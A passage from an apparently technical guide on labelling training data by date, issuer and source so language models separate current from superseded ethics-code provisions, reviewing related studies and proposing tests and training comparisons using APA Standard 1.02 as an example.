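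The researchers checked this by training simple classifiers to recover the label from the models' internal activations. After five symbols, classifiers for the models trained with three or five choices did no better than chance. With 50 or 100 symbols, they did nearly as well as those for the unlabelled model. All the models had almost the same average loss on unlabelled text, so a curator who tracked only that loss would miss the problem.

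The same trade-off could affect questions about codes. Suppose someone asks whether a therapist may date a former client. A short question doesn't specify the therapist's profession, while a longer one might mention a licensed psychologist and a complaint to the American Psychological Association. In the invented figures below, any answer based on the wrong issuer's code counts as wrong.

| Question and training | Right issuer | Right rule for that issuer | Right answer |
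|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no issuer labels | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Short, with issuer labels | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| Long, no issuer labels | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Long, with issuer labels | 95% | 95% | 90% |

Real questions usually contain more clues than five symbols of an artificial language. The word "psychologist" alone rules out many issuers. The labels in the experiment also determined the grammar exactly, whereas a web page's source only loosely predicts its text. The collapse to zero is therefore unlikely to occur with real data, but the effect may go in the same direction.

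Higuchi and colleagues advise against labels that contain more detail than a typical prompt reveals, but Fan and colleagues found that only detailed labels improve general scores. The two results are compatible, because the gains from detailed labels came with five examples in the prompt, but a curator still has to choose how much detail to include. Labelling the issuer and the type of text seems a reasonable compromise. Questions often imply a profession, and therefore an issuer, but almost never a particular web page. In the grammar experiment, the model trained with one choice lost less than a point on the five-symbol test and scored best with 25 symbols.

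### Labels for source, content and stability

Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, tried labels that describe a document in general terms. Each label has three parts:

- **Source:** where the text comes from, such as an academic, government, media or personal site.
- **Content:** what kind of text it is, such as news, opinion, reference or instruction.
- **Stability:** how long the information should remain valid, from "ephemeral" (share prices) through "decaying" (software documentation) and "long-term" (history) to "evergreen" (mathematics).

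A small language model assigned the labels after reading each document and its address. Li and colleagues then trained Gao and colleagues' finished 1.6-billion-parameter model on 8 billion more tokens, with each document's label placed before its text. The resulting model averaged 53.5% on ten tests. A copy trained further on the same text without labels averaged 51.6% and scored lower on all ten. The test questions had no labels for either model.

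The researchers also put different labels in front of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Source in the label | Content | Stability | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (X) | Opinion | Ephemeral | 34.75 |
| Community (4chan) | Opinion | Ephemeral | 35.07 |
| Community (Reddit) | Discussion | Ephemeral | 35.35 |
| No label | – | – | 36.61 |
| Academic (official documentation) | Instructional | Long-term | 37.89 |
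| Publication (official FAQ) | Instructional | Long-term | 40.39 |

The rise from 36.6 to 40.4 with the "Official FAQ" label shows that the model can respond to a description of a source. The content and stability labels were also present, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the source. The two official sources in the table have the same content and stability labels but differ by 2.5 points, so official status cannot explain the whole gain. Part of it may come from the FAQ format, since TruthfulQA also consists of questions and answers.

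When Li and colleagues removed one part of the label at a time, the average hardly changed. It was 53.48% with all three parts, 53.43% without the source, 53.46% without the content and 53.32% without the stability. These differences of 0.02 to 0.16 points are too small to support their conclusion that each part contributes something. Without the stability label, the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 36.61 to 37.87.

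Stability was also the hardest part to assign. On 1,000 documents, the small model's labels agreed with those of two larger commercial models 81.8% of the time for source, 82.6% for content and 75.5% for stability.

A stability label describes how long a text should remain useful, not whether it is in force, so it can't identify superseded codes. Both versions of Standard 1.02 would probably be labeled "long-term", and an emergency rule might be labeled "ephemeral" while it is fully binding. A program can estimate a text's likely lifespan by reading it, but it can't learn from the 2002 code that the association amended it in 2010, so that information has to come from the status in the register.

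KoCo's source categories are too broad to identify an issuer. "Organization" would probably cover both the American Psychological Association and Physicians for Human Rights, which campaigned against the association's rule. The method is more useful for labelling the type of commentary, since there is too much commentary to label by hand. Li and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the labelling model with a much smaller classifier trained on 50,000 examples, so the labelling need not take much compute.

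### Citing the source of a rule

Putting a source label in front of a document teaches the model to predict the text from its source. A user who pastes in a rule and asks where it comes from needs the model to predict the source from the text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried to teach models to cite the training documents behind their answers.

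They first continued pretraining an existing model on 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people. Each document had a unique identifier made from the first three letters of the surnames of the people in it. They then finetuned the model on questions about some of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the rest. When asked where Lora Johnston works, for example, the model had to give her employer and then "bro-goo-aus-joh".

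Khalifa and colleagues report reasonable attribution, with no large loss in the model's general ability to predict text. Repetition was important, so they gave the model several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. The position of the identifier also mattered, since placing it only at the end of the document did not prepare the model to cite documents outside the finetuning set. They also tried repeating the identifier after every sentence, and having the model write the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

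To save computation, training programs often pack several short documents into one sequence, and the model can then connect one document's issuer label to another's text. For example, it could associate the American Psychological Association's name with a blog post packed next to the association's code. Khalifa and colleagues found in early trials that packing documents this way severely hurt attribution, so they blocked attention between documents. Gao and colleagues did the same because it made training faster and improved results.

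Citing a code differs from citing the experiment's invented documents because each fact in the experiment appeared in only one document, while a standard may appear in hundreds of copies. Giving each copy its own identifier would be pointless, so a curator would give all copies of one version the same identifier, perhaps the provision's permanent name and effective date. The surnames in the experiment's questions also hinted at the identifier, but a question about a rule might not contain such a hint.

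### Learning which sources to trust

Source labels can also affect how much a model relies on a text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they replaced with random strings. Some training examples were definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and others were questions and answers about "xyz".

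Every definition started with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with tag A matched the answers to questions elsewhere in the data, while those with tag B did not. For example, if a definition with tag A linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the question of what "xyz" did had the answer "queen". In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions with both tags but without any questions or answers. When they asked about the new names, the model used the tag A definitions more than the tag B ones. It had learned in the first stage which tag marked reliable definitions, a process the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

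The effect was small but statistically reliable, and it was stronger in larger models. It was not entirely consistent, because on direct questions about whom a name stood for, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with tag A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. All the data were artificial, and the researchers consider it an open question whether the effect occurs with ordinary training text.

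Another test used tags that were only partly reliable. When half the definitions with tag A were true, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether each definition matched the other data. When 95% of the definitions with tag A were true and only 5% of those with tag B, the model relied more on the tag. It absorbed the few false definitions with tag A more than the few true ones with tag B, even though the rest of the data contradicted the false ones.

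### Whether issuer labels teach deference

This result supports the objection that issuer labels may teach deference instead of attribution. In 2007, for example, the American Psychological Association's code permitted psychologists to follow the law. A model that learned deference would treat this permission as right because it came from the association, instead of only reporting that the code contained it.

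In 2007 the permission in Standard 1.02 was official and in force, while the case against it came from campaigners and commentators. A model that had learned to associate official labels with reliable text and opinion pieces with unreliable text would have discounted the arguments that later prevailed. In the KoCo results, labels for personal opinion lowered the score on TruthfulQA and official labels raised it, which suggests that models can form such associations. These associations may be useful for questions of fact, but an issuer's approval of a rule is much weaker evidence that the rule is good.

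A defender of issuer labels can reply that the label records only who adopted a rule, not whether the rule is good. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the tag gained influence because it predicted which answers appeared elsewhere, and it lost that influence when it predicted nothing. The curator can partly control what an issuer's name predicts. Keeping criticism at full weight, with labels of the same form, shows the model that other people reject some of the issuer's rules. Keeping superseded versions under the issuer's name shows that the issuer sometimes changed its mind. The label "type: code" is also safer than "official" or "authoritative", which encourage the model to treat the text as correct.

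Leaving out the labels would not prevent deference either. A professional body's wording appears in hundreds of copies, and a model trained without labels would still learn to repeat it because it is common. With labels, the model can at least connect the wording to the body that adopted it.

The reply is weaker where other text treats the code as the correct answer. Exam-preparation guides mark an answer right if it matches the current code, and licensing board decisions discipline people who break it. These texts resemble the questions and answers that made tag A trustworthy, and they may far outnumber criticisms of the code. Some deference to the code is appropriate because the association decides what its members must do, but deference becomes harmful when it extends to questions about what is right.

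A curator could test whether issuer labels affect a model's assessment of rules by showing it the same invented rule under several issuers' labels. The model's output should name the labeled issuer as the adopter, but its assessment of whether the rule is good should not change with the label.

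## Asking a trained model for the current standard

Date labels help a trained model only if the question includes a date. Most users who ask whether a psychologist may follow the law when it conflicts with the ethics code don't mention a year, so the developer has to decide which date the model should assume.

### Choosing the default date

The model could use today's date, the latest date in its training data, or a date in the facts of the case. The table compares these options for a model trained on text up to mid-2026, using a hypothetical in which the American Psychological Association (APA) adopts a new code in 2027.

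| Question | Today's date | Latest training date | Date in the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in 2026: may a psychologist follow the law if the conflict is unresolvable? | 2010 wording (right) | 2010 wording (right) | None given |
| Asked in 2026: a psychologist did so in 2005. Was that a breach? | 2010 wording (wrong) | 2010 wording (wrong) | 2002 wording (right) |
| Asked in 2028: the first question again | 2027 wording, which the model has never seen | 2010 wording (out of date) | None given |

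If the facts include a date, the model should use the standard from that date. If they don't and the user wants advice, it should use today's date, unless that is later than its training data. Asked in 2028, it would probably produce the 2010 wording whatever date it assumed, so it should say "as of mid-2026" and suggest checking for a newer code. For codes, the safest date to state is the day the curator last checked the register, which may be earlier than the last crawl.

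When a question describes past events without dating them, such as "Did my former therapist break the rules?", the model should ask when the events happened or explain how the answer depends on the year.

Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. A model may be able to repeat this date without otherwise using it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports a test in which researchers told a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250. They asked the model for the year and checked at which year its verbs switched from past to present or future tense when it continued phrases like "In 2024 there".

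After fine-tuning with a dated system prompt, the model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, up from 50.7% without that training, but its verb tenses matched the year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the other models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the right year, but its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases. The tests did not cover the choice between versions of a rule, so a developer would have to check whether the model chooses the version that matches the date in the prompt.

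### A 2005 case under Standard 1.02

Suppose a user asks in 2026: "In March 2005, a state law conflicted with an APA member's duties under the ethics code. She made known her commitment to the code and tried to resolve the conflict, but couldn't, so she followed the law. A former client has now complained. Did she breach Standard 1.02?"

1. **Find the issuer.** The question concerns a member of the American Psychological Association, so its code applies. A state licensing board might use different rules.
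2. **Find the date that matters.** The conduct was in 2005 and the complaint in 2026. The APA (2010) goes by the date of the conduct. APTA, for physical therapists, and HPCA, in New South Wales, also apply their new codes only to conduct from the start date onwards.
3. **Find the version.** March 2005 falls between June 1, 2003 and May 31, 2010, so the 2002 wording applies.
4. **Match the training labels.** The system puts "issuer: American Psychological Association; type: code; in force: 2005" before the question.
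5. **Apply the rule.** The 2002 wording let her follow the law after trying to resolve the conflict, so on these facts she did not breach Standard 1.02. She may have breached another standard.
6. **State the version and its dates.** The answer should add that the permission ended on June 1, 2010.

One complaint can also involve two query dates. APA's *2002 Ethics Code* (2002) refers readers to the "current Rules" for its complaint procedures. If the user also asked how the association would investigate, the answer should probably come from the 2026 procedures, even though the 2002 wording governs the conduct.

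A program that took the latest date in the question would go wrong at step 2. A model can do this step itself, and hints about timing improved most models' choice of law in the Chinese cases. Step 6 lets the user check the result, but models often get dates wrong even when the answer is right. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on current facts. On its Wikipedia questions, scores fell by an average of 21.7% when the dates also had to be right. The system should therefore take effective dates from the register where it can.

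### Moving a model to a chosen year

Researchers have also tried to change the year a model assumes when a question has no date. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAQA, a test built from Wikipedia tables. Its 20,148 questions, such as who won the latest edition of an award, each have at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's answers best matched the facts of 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022.

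Zhao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting:** they added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five example questions answered as of 2022.
- **Fine-tuning to a year:** they trained the model on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers but no dates. They chose questions for which the model already sometimes produced the right answer, because training it on facts it doesn't know may encourage it to make things up.
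- **Adaptive fine-tuning:** for each question, they used the latest year whose answer the model seemed to know, and trained it to state that year before answering.

The table gives F1 scores for the 70-billion-parameter model. The last column uses each answer's best match among the correct answers from every year.

| Method | Answers for 2022 | Answers for any year |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
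| Prompting to 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the 2022 score by 62%, and prompting raised it nearly as much without changing the model. The any-year scores barely moved, so the model seems to have become better at selecting among facts it had already learned. It still usually failed to give the 2022 answer. Fine-tuning could also raise the score on 2010 answers, to as much as 2.8 times the original.

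Zhao and colleagues found that 2019 was still the easiest year to align Llama 2 to, perhaps because the web had less text about later years. The web also has less text about a new edition of a code than about older ones. For codes, adaptive fine-tuning seems the best approach, because users can tell when an answer may be out of date if it includes its year.

*Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2025) describes a way to direct Llama 2 to a particular year by changing its internal activations instead of retraining it. The method runs a short text such as "2022" through the model, records the activations at chosen layers, scales them, and adds them to those for the question. When asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the 7-billion-parameter model then changed its answer from Yoshihide Suga to Fumio Kishida, who held the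 office in 2022. Scores improved by up to 44% compared with asking undated questions and up to 16% compared with naming the year in the question, and were similar to those from fine-tuning. The method needs access to the model's internals, which most users don't have, so it is mainly an option for developers.

### Asking a model to ignore later knowledge

Forecasting researchers often want a model to answer as if its training had ended earlier. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three models an earlier cutoff date in the prompt. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time for facts and 70.0% for word meanings, but only 19.2% of the time when an event after that date affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed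 them came after the cutoff.

Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of them, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3. But *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to think step by step could hurt. GPT-4o got 50.5% of the indirect questions right with a plain cutoff instruction and 25.1% with step-by-step reasoning. It got 66.4% right when it first restated its cutoff and then briefly recalled relevant facts with their years.

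These scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same cutoff instruction and measure of success, GPT-4o scored 14% in the 2025 study and 57% in the later one, which kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

A model that appears to obey an instruction to ignore later knowledge may still be using it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to forecast events using only what was known before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast events from before their real training cutoffs no better than events from after them, but it closed only 48% of this gap in performance. The reasoning models had larger remaining gaps than the other models, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no explicit reference to later information.

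The 2005 complaint is easier than these tests in one respect, because the model only has to select the 2002 wording and is allowed to know about the amendment. It most resembles the questions about facts, where prompting worked fairly well. Asking what a 2005 ethics course should have taught about court orders is harder, because the rule affects the answer without being its subject. A separate model trained only on earlier text is still the safer choice for estimating how psychologists interpreted the permission in 2008.

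### Whether post-training preserves date labels

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. This post-training could weaken what the model learned from date prefixes, or leave it intact but unused.

In the study of the current year, the year OLMo 2 implied through verb tense formed during pretraining and persisted through post-training. The ability to state a consistent current year appeared only with fine-tuning. In eight runs, the researchers shifted every year in the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount. The stated year moved to within a year of the target every time, but the year implied by verb tense matched the target in only one run. This is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that associations between dates and text from pretraining can be hard to change through fine-tuning. It is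 unknown whether this holds for an association between a year and one wording of a rule, which appears far less often than verb tenses.

An association can survive without controlling the model's answers. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on NaturalQuestions, an ordinary question-and-answer dataset, the model's default year moved to 2017, probably because much of the dataset's information dates from around then. A developer could similarly undo a curator's default by fine-tuning on undated ethics questions with old answers.

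In pretraining, the date label comes at the start of a document, but in a conversation it may follow a long system prompt or appear halfway through the user's question. The web-address models still responded to labels after an unlabelled cooldown, but the cooldown used ordinary documents, not conversations.

Including dates in some fine-tuning examples is a sensible precaution. The rise from 50.7% to 94.6% in stating the prompted year suggests this helps. For Standard 1.02, the developer could ask the same question about conduct in 2005, about conduct in 2012, and with no date, and vary the answer accordingly. The developer should follow Zhao and colleagues in using versions the model can already recall.

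No published study appears to have pretrained a model with date prefixes and then measured how full post-training changes its response to dates. The brief fine-tuning that Dhingra and colleagues used was a much smaller change than turning a model into an assistant. The effect of reinforcement learning is especially uncertain. It could teach the model to ignore dates if the people or models judging answers reward those that give the current rule without checking the date of the facts.

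### Supplying the right version with the question

The main alternative to curation is retrieval, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this on German law. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 697 questions from successive versions of six statutes, including the civil, tax and criminal procedure codes. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked them and accepted 312, of three kinds:

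- **115 on recent amendments**, made after the tested models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. This was valid because the law had stopped requiring a signed letter on January 1.
- **113 on earlier law.** In one, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful then, but an amendment that August allowed it.
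- **84 on earlier law with several provisions.** In one, a company sues its auditor for €1.2 million over a mistake made in 2020, when the law capped damages at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million.

The researchers tested each model in four settings. One provided no documents, one provided web search, and two used a database of dated statutes. In both database settings, the model identified the statute, while a program extracted the date of the facts from the question and removed every version not in force on that date. One setting then used a search for the six passages closest in meaning to the question, and the other had the model choose sections from the table of contents. Both gave the model the full text of the sections found.

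Another Gemini model graded the answers. In a check of 192 answers, its scores correlated at 0.85 with a legal expert's. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome, and the second is the percentage that applied fully correct versions of the law.

| Model and questions | No documents | Web search | Dated search by meaning | Dated table of contents |
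|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendments | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 75 | 83 / 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendments | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 87 / 70 | 83 / 71 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, earlier law | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 56 | 73 / 48 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, several provisions | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 57 / 40 | 62 / 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier law | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 73 | 81 / 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 74 / 52 | 79 / 67 |
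| DeepSeek V3.2, earlier law | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 48 | 44 / 47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, several provisions | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 39 / 30 | 45 / 32 |

Dated retrieval had the highest outcome scores in every row. The outcome scores without documents are inflated, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of outcomes right on recent amendments, but none of its answers had fully correct legal reasoning.

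Web search was less reliable. Its average outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for questions set before October 30, 2014 than for later ones. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour current versions of statutes. They found no significant difference by date in the other settings, so their evidence that the models themselves are biased toward newer law is mixed. When they removed the date filter on a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially, though they give no figures.

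The setting without documents may understate how well the models can answer from training alone. The prompt required them to answer only from the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient, but it included no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 single-provision questions on earlier law in this setting, and at most one with dated retrieval. The questions also suit the filter because they contain explicit dates that a simple program can extract. Real users may instead write "when I was a trainee".

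### What retrieval cannot repair

Retrieval works better than curation for direct questions about what a code says. A developer can add a new edition on the day it takes effect, without retraining the model, and the user can read the source. Curation cannot teach a model about amendments made after its training, and a model may never learn the exact wording of a rarely copied code.

Retrieval helps only if the model searches. Someone who asks for help drafting a clinic's policy on court orders may not mention the ethics code, and the model may write the policy from memory. In the web-search setting, the ChatGPT and Claude models decided whether to search. A model that confidently reproduces a withdrawn rule may not search for the current one. Similar judgements arise when a model grades a student's essay or advises a worried therapist, and the quality of its training data matters most in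 these cases.

Mistakes can also occur before and after the search. If the model confuses the two associations called APA, a date filter will return the current version of the wrong association's code. If an issuer has withdrawn a rule without replacing it, as the American Bar Association did with Standard 206, the filter returns nothing, and the model may fall back on the old rule. Even with the right text, the model may apply a change only partly, as Zeng and colleagues found with medical guidance.

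How much curation adds depends on how often the model answers without documents. If *u* is the share of questions that use retrieval, *r* is the accuracy with it and *c* the accuracy without it, then

overall accuracy = *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *c*

With invented values of *u* = 60%, *r* = 80% and *c* = 40%, overall accuracy is 64%. Raising *c* to 60% through better training data would bring it to 72%, and so would using retrieval for 80% of questions instead of 60%. If the system already used retrieval for 95% of questions, the same improvement in training data would add only one percentage point.

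Those values of *c* are guesses, because nobody appears to have compared curation and retrieval on the same questions. As far as is known, none of the models in the German study trained with labels showing when each law applied, so their results without documents do not test curation. A developer can start by building the register of versions and effective dates, since both dated retrieval and training labels need it.

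## Testing whether the model separates current from past standards

A curator can also use the register of versions and effective dates to build a test. For each test item, the curator picks a provision whose amendment reversed the answer to some question, then asks the model that question in four forms. The table uses Standard 1.02 of the American Psychological Association's code as an example.

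| Form | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Does the code expressly let psychologists follow the law if they cannot resolve a conflict between the two? | No |
| Dated to the old version | Did it in 2007? | Yes |
| Dated to the new version | Did it in 2015? | No |
| Case | A psychologist tried to resolve such a conflict in 2008, failed, and followed the law. A client complained in 2012. Did Standard 1.02 permit this? | Yes |

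The case contains two dates, so a model that simply uses the later one will get it wrong. In half of the cases, the conduct should fall under the new version of the rule, because otherwise a model that always applied the old rule would answer every case correctly.

Questions should give a year rather than an edition, because "under the 2002 code" reveals which version to use. Guan and colleagues tried both approaches with clinical guidelines. When they asked for older advice, they gave the guideline's own year. In their year-by-year test, they asked about the most recent guideline on or before a given year, so the model had to work out which version applied. The second phrasing is closer to what users need.

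The correct answers also need to be balanced between yes and no. In the same year-by-year test, MedGemma-4B accepted both the old and the new recommendation in every year for 52.7% of the items. If the old rule in a test were always the permissive one, a model that tends to accept both rules would appear to know past standards very well.

The curator should check that each amendment changed the rule. Zeng and colleagues kept a revision only if the old guideline supported the old advice, the new guideline supported the new advice, both addressed the same point, and the difference was clinically meaningful. This check removed 140 of 1,849 candidates. A language model extracted and checked the candidates, so for a code of ethics a person should confirm every item.

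### Provisions that never changed

A model could do well on amended provisions by learning to give the opposite of today's rule whenever the date is early. To catch this, the curator asks the same four questions about provisions that have not changed. Standard 10.08, on relationships with former clients, has set a two-year minimum since the current code took effect, so the answers for 2007 and 2015 should match.

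The test should include about as many unchanged provisions as amended ones, drawn from the same codes. Provisions that an issuer reworded without changing their effect are a harder control, because the answer stays the same even though the text differs between editions.

### Scoring answers by version

A single accuracy figure combines different kinds of error. The test should separately count answers that match the right version of the standard, the wrong version and neither, as TSQA does for dated facts and Guan and colleagues do for clinical guidelines.

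The counts still need some care. On the guidelines, GPT-4o chose the outdated advice in 7.6% of its answers and GPT-5 in 15.1%, which makes GPT-4o look twice as good at avoiding old rules. But GPT-4o answered "I don't know" 36.7% of the time, against 2.5% for GPT-5. A fairer comparison uses only the answers that match one of the two versions:

wrong-version rate = wrong version / (right version + wrong version)

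This gives a rate of 14.4% for GPT-4o and 17.6% for GPT-5. The curator should report the rate with the share of irrelevant answers and refusals, and calculate it separately for each form of the question. For a question about 2007, the current rule counts as the wrong version.

Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give an outdated label because of faulty reasoning rather than outdated knowledge. But when they read a large number of the models' explanations, they found that references to old reviews were the most common reason for the mistakes.

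### Recall and application

A model may state the 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 correctly and then judge a 2008 case by today's rule, as many models seem to do in TALD-Bench. The test should therefore include a recall question, such as "What did Standard 1.02 say in 2008 about conflicts that psychologists could not resolve?", and compare the answer with the model's verdict on the case. Shen and colleagues similarly separate knowledge from behaviour for Australian codes, testing the first with 1,377 multiple-choice questions and the second with 2,612 open-ended ones.

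Some provisions suit only part of the test. One of Anichkov and colleagues' readers went through 745 clauses of professional codes and found only 155 that the text of an answer could break. A duty to keep records for seven years, for instance, can support a recall question or a case, but a model cannot breach it by writing something.

The curator can also supply the right version of the rule with the question. If the model answers correctly only then, it probably has not learned the rule or cannot retrieve it from memory. If it fails even with the text, it has trouble applying the rule, which date labels are unlikely to fix. Zeng and colleagues include this comparison in their benchmark, where one condition supplies no guideline, one supplies the old advice and one adds the new evidence.

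Their results are a reason to score an answer's completeness separately from its verdict. When new advice replaced the old outright, 94.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers recognised the replacement, but only 41.1% incorporated it fully. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the model's answers and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong and 83 were still clinically correct.

### Comparing training runs

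To find out which part of the curation helped, a developer has to train several models that differ only in data preparation. Date prefixes, issuer labels and lower weights for superseded versions can each be on or off, giving eight combinations. A ninth run uses date prefixes with randomly assigned dates. The scores below are invented and show accuracy on questions dated to the old version.

| Date prefixes | Issuer labels | Status weights | Accuracy (%) |
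|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 40 |
| Off | On | Off | 42 |
| Off | Off | On | 30 |
| Off | On | On | 32 |
| On | Off | Off | 60 |
| On | On | Off | 63 |
| On | Off | On | 58 |
| On | On | On | 61 |
| Random | Off | Off | 41 |

The four runs with correct dates average 60.5% and the four without dates average 36%, so dates add 24.5 points. Status weights lower the average by 6 points overall, by 10 without dates and by 2 with them. The drop is larger without dates because the model is trained on fewer old copies and has no other way to distinguish them from current ones. A developer who trained only the plain model and the one with all the additions would see a rise from 40% to 61% and could not tell which additions caused it.

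For the random run, the curator shuffles the dates among the copies of each code. Each date still occurs as often as before but no longer indicates which wording follows. In the example, this run scores about the same as the run without labels, so the gain must come from the information in the dates. This control matters because in Gao and colleagues' experiment with web addresses, random strings worked just as well as the addresses on general tests. However, those strings still grouped pages from the same site, while shuffling the dates also removes such grouping.

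All nine models should answer the same questions twice, first with the year written in ordinary words and then with the year in the label format used in training. Otherwise a model trained with dates may score higher only because it alone was given the year the question is about. This seems to have put the undated model at a disadvantage in Dhingra and colleagues' TempLAMA results.

Training nine models the size of DatedGPT's would take about 18,000 GPU-hours, which a well-funded group can afford. But models that small may not remember a code that appears only a few times in the corpus, and if all nine score near chance, comparing them is uninformative. A developer could therefore add invented codes to the corpus, choosing how many copies of each version to include, and use real codes to check whether the results carry over.

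### How many items the test needs

Suppose that one model answers 60% of 400 items correctly and another answers 70%. If the items are independent and each model gets its own set, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 0.034

The rise of 10 points is about three standard errors, and the true difference probably lies between 3 and 17 points.

Items from one code are not independent, though. A model that has seen many copies of a code will tend to get most of its provisions right, and one that confuses two issuers will get many wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

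1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items per code and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a code, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table assumes *ρ* = 0.2, which is a guess.

| Source of the 400 items | Variance multiplied by | Standard error (points) | Rise of 10 points in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 codes, 1 item each | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 200 codes, 2 items each | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
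| 40 codes, 10 items each | 2.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

With 40 codes, the same rise could be chance. Adding codes therefore helps more than adding questions about the codes already in the test. Zeng and colleagues had 1,709 revisions from only 308 guideline updates, so they calculated their margins of error by update. They also kept all revisions of a guideline in the same part of their dataset. A curator who uses some items to choose a sampling weight and others for the final test should likewise split them by code.

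Giving both models the same items makes the comparison somewhat more precise. If 70 answers change from wrong to right and 30 change from right to wrong, the rise is still 10 points, but the standard error drops from 3.4 to 2.4 before any allowance for clustering. Neither standard error includes the randomness of training. Two models trained on the same data can score differently because of their random starting values, so the developer should repeat at least the runs that matter most.

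Guan and colleagues' year-by-year percentages are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests that they tested only about 55 recommendations. GPT-5's score of 3.6% for correctly dated changes would then represent two recommendations, and GPT-4.1's 1.8% would represent one.

Finding 400 reversed provisions may be the hardest part. The 2010 and 2016 amendments to the American Psychological Association's code changed only three standards. Anichkov and colleagues collected 53 Russian codes with 3,712 clauses, so a broad search could yield enough. But nobody appears to have counted how many such clauses have an earlier version with a different answer.

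### Sensitivity to wording

A model may date a rule correctly in one phrasing but not in another. Herel, Mikolov and colleagues tested this in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) with more than 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024, each with four paraphrases. They put a sentence such as "It is 13 April, 2022" before a headline, calculated the model's probability for the whole text with each possible date, and took the most probable date as its answer.

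The best model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, chose the right year for 55.2% of the events. Herel and colleagues report that when it dated the original headline correctly, it also dated only 39.4% of the paraphrases correctly. The lowest score in the study is 11.1%, below the 14% expected from guessing among seven years, so the published figures may be shares of all events rather than only those the model first dated correctly. In that case, Gemma 2 kept about 71% of its right answers when the headlines were paraphrased. Even then, a test with one phrasing per item would misjudge a fair number of items.

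The date format also affected accuracy. In a trial with three small models, the best format led to the right year 31.5% of the time, compared with 26.7% for dates written like "2022-04-13". Tuning the 27-billion-parameter Gemma to follow instructions lowered its accuracy from 55.2% to 44.1%. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore overestimate how well the finished assistant separates dates. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be more consistent.

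Herel and colleagues' method needs no grader, which is an advantage for the nine training runs. For Standard 1.02, the developer can give the model a year and the opening that both wordings share, then compare the probabilities of "make" and "clarify" as the next word.

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) changed the dates in questions put to six models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4. The table shows how many of its correct answers each model lost.

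| Change to the question | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| "In 2019" became "five years ago" or similar | 28–50% |
| The year was removed | 40–49% |
| The question asked when a fact held, not what was true that year | 47–68% |

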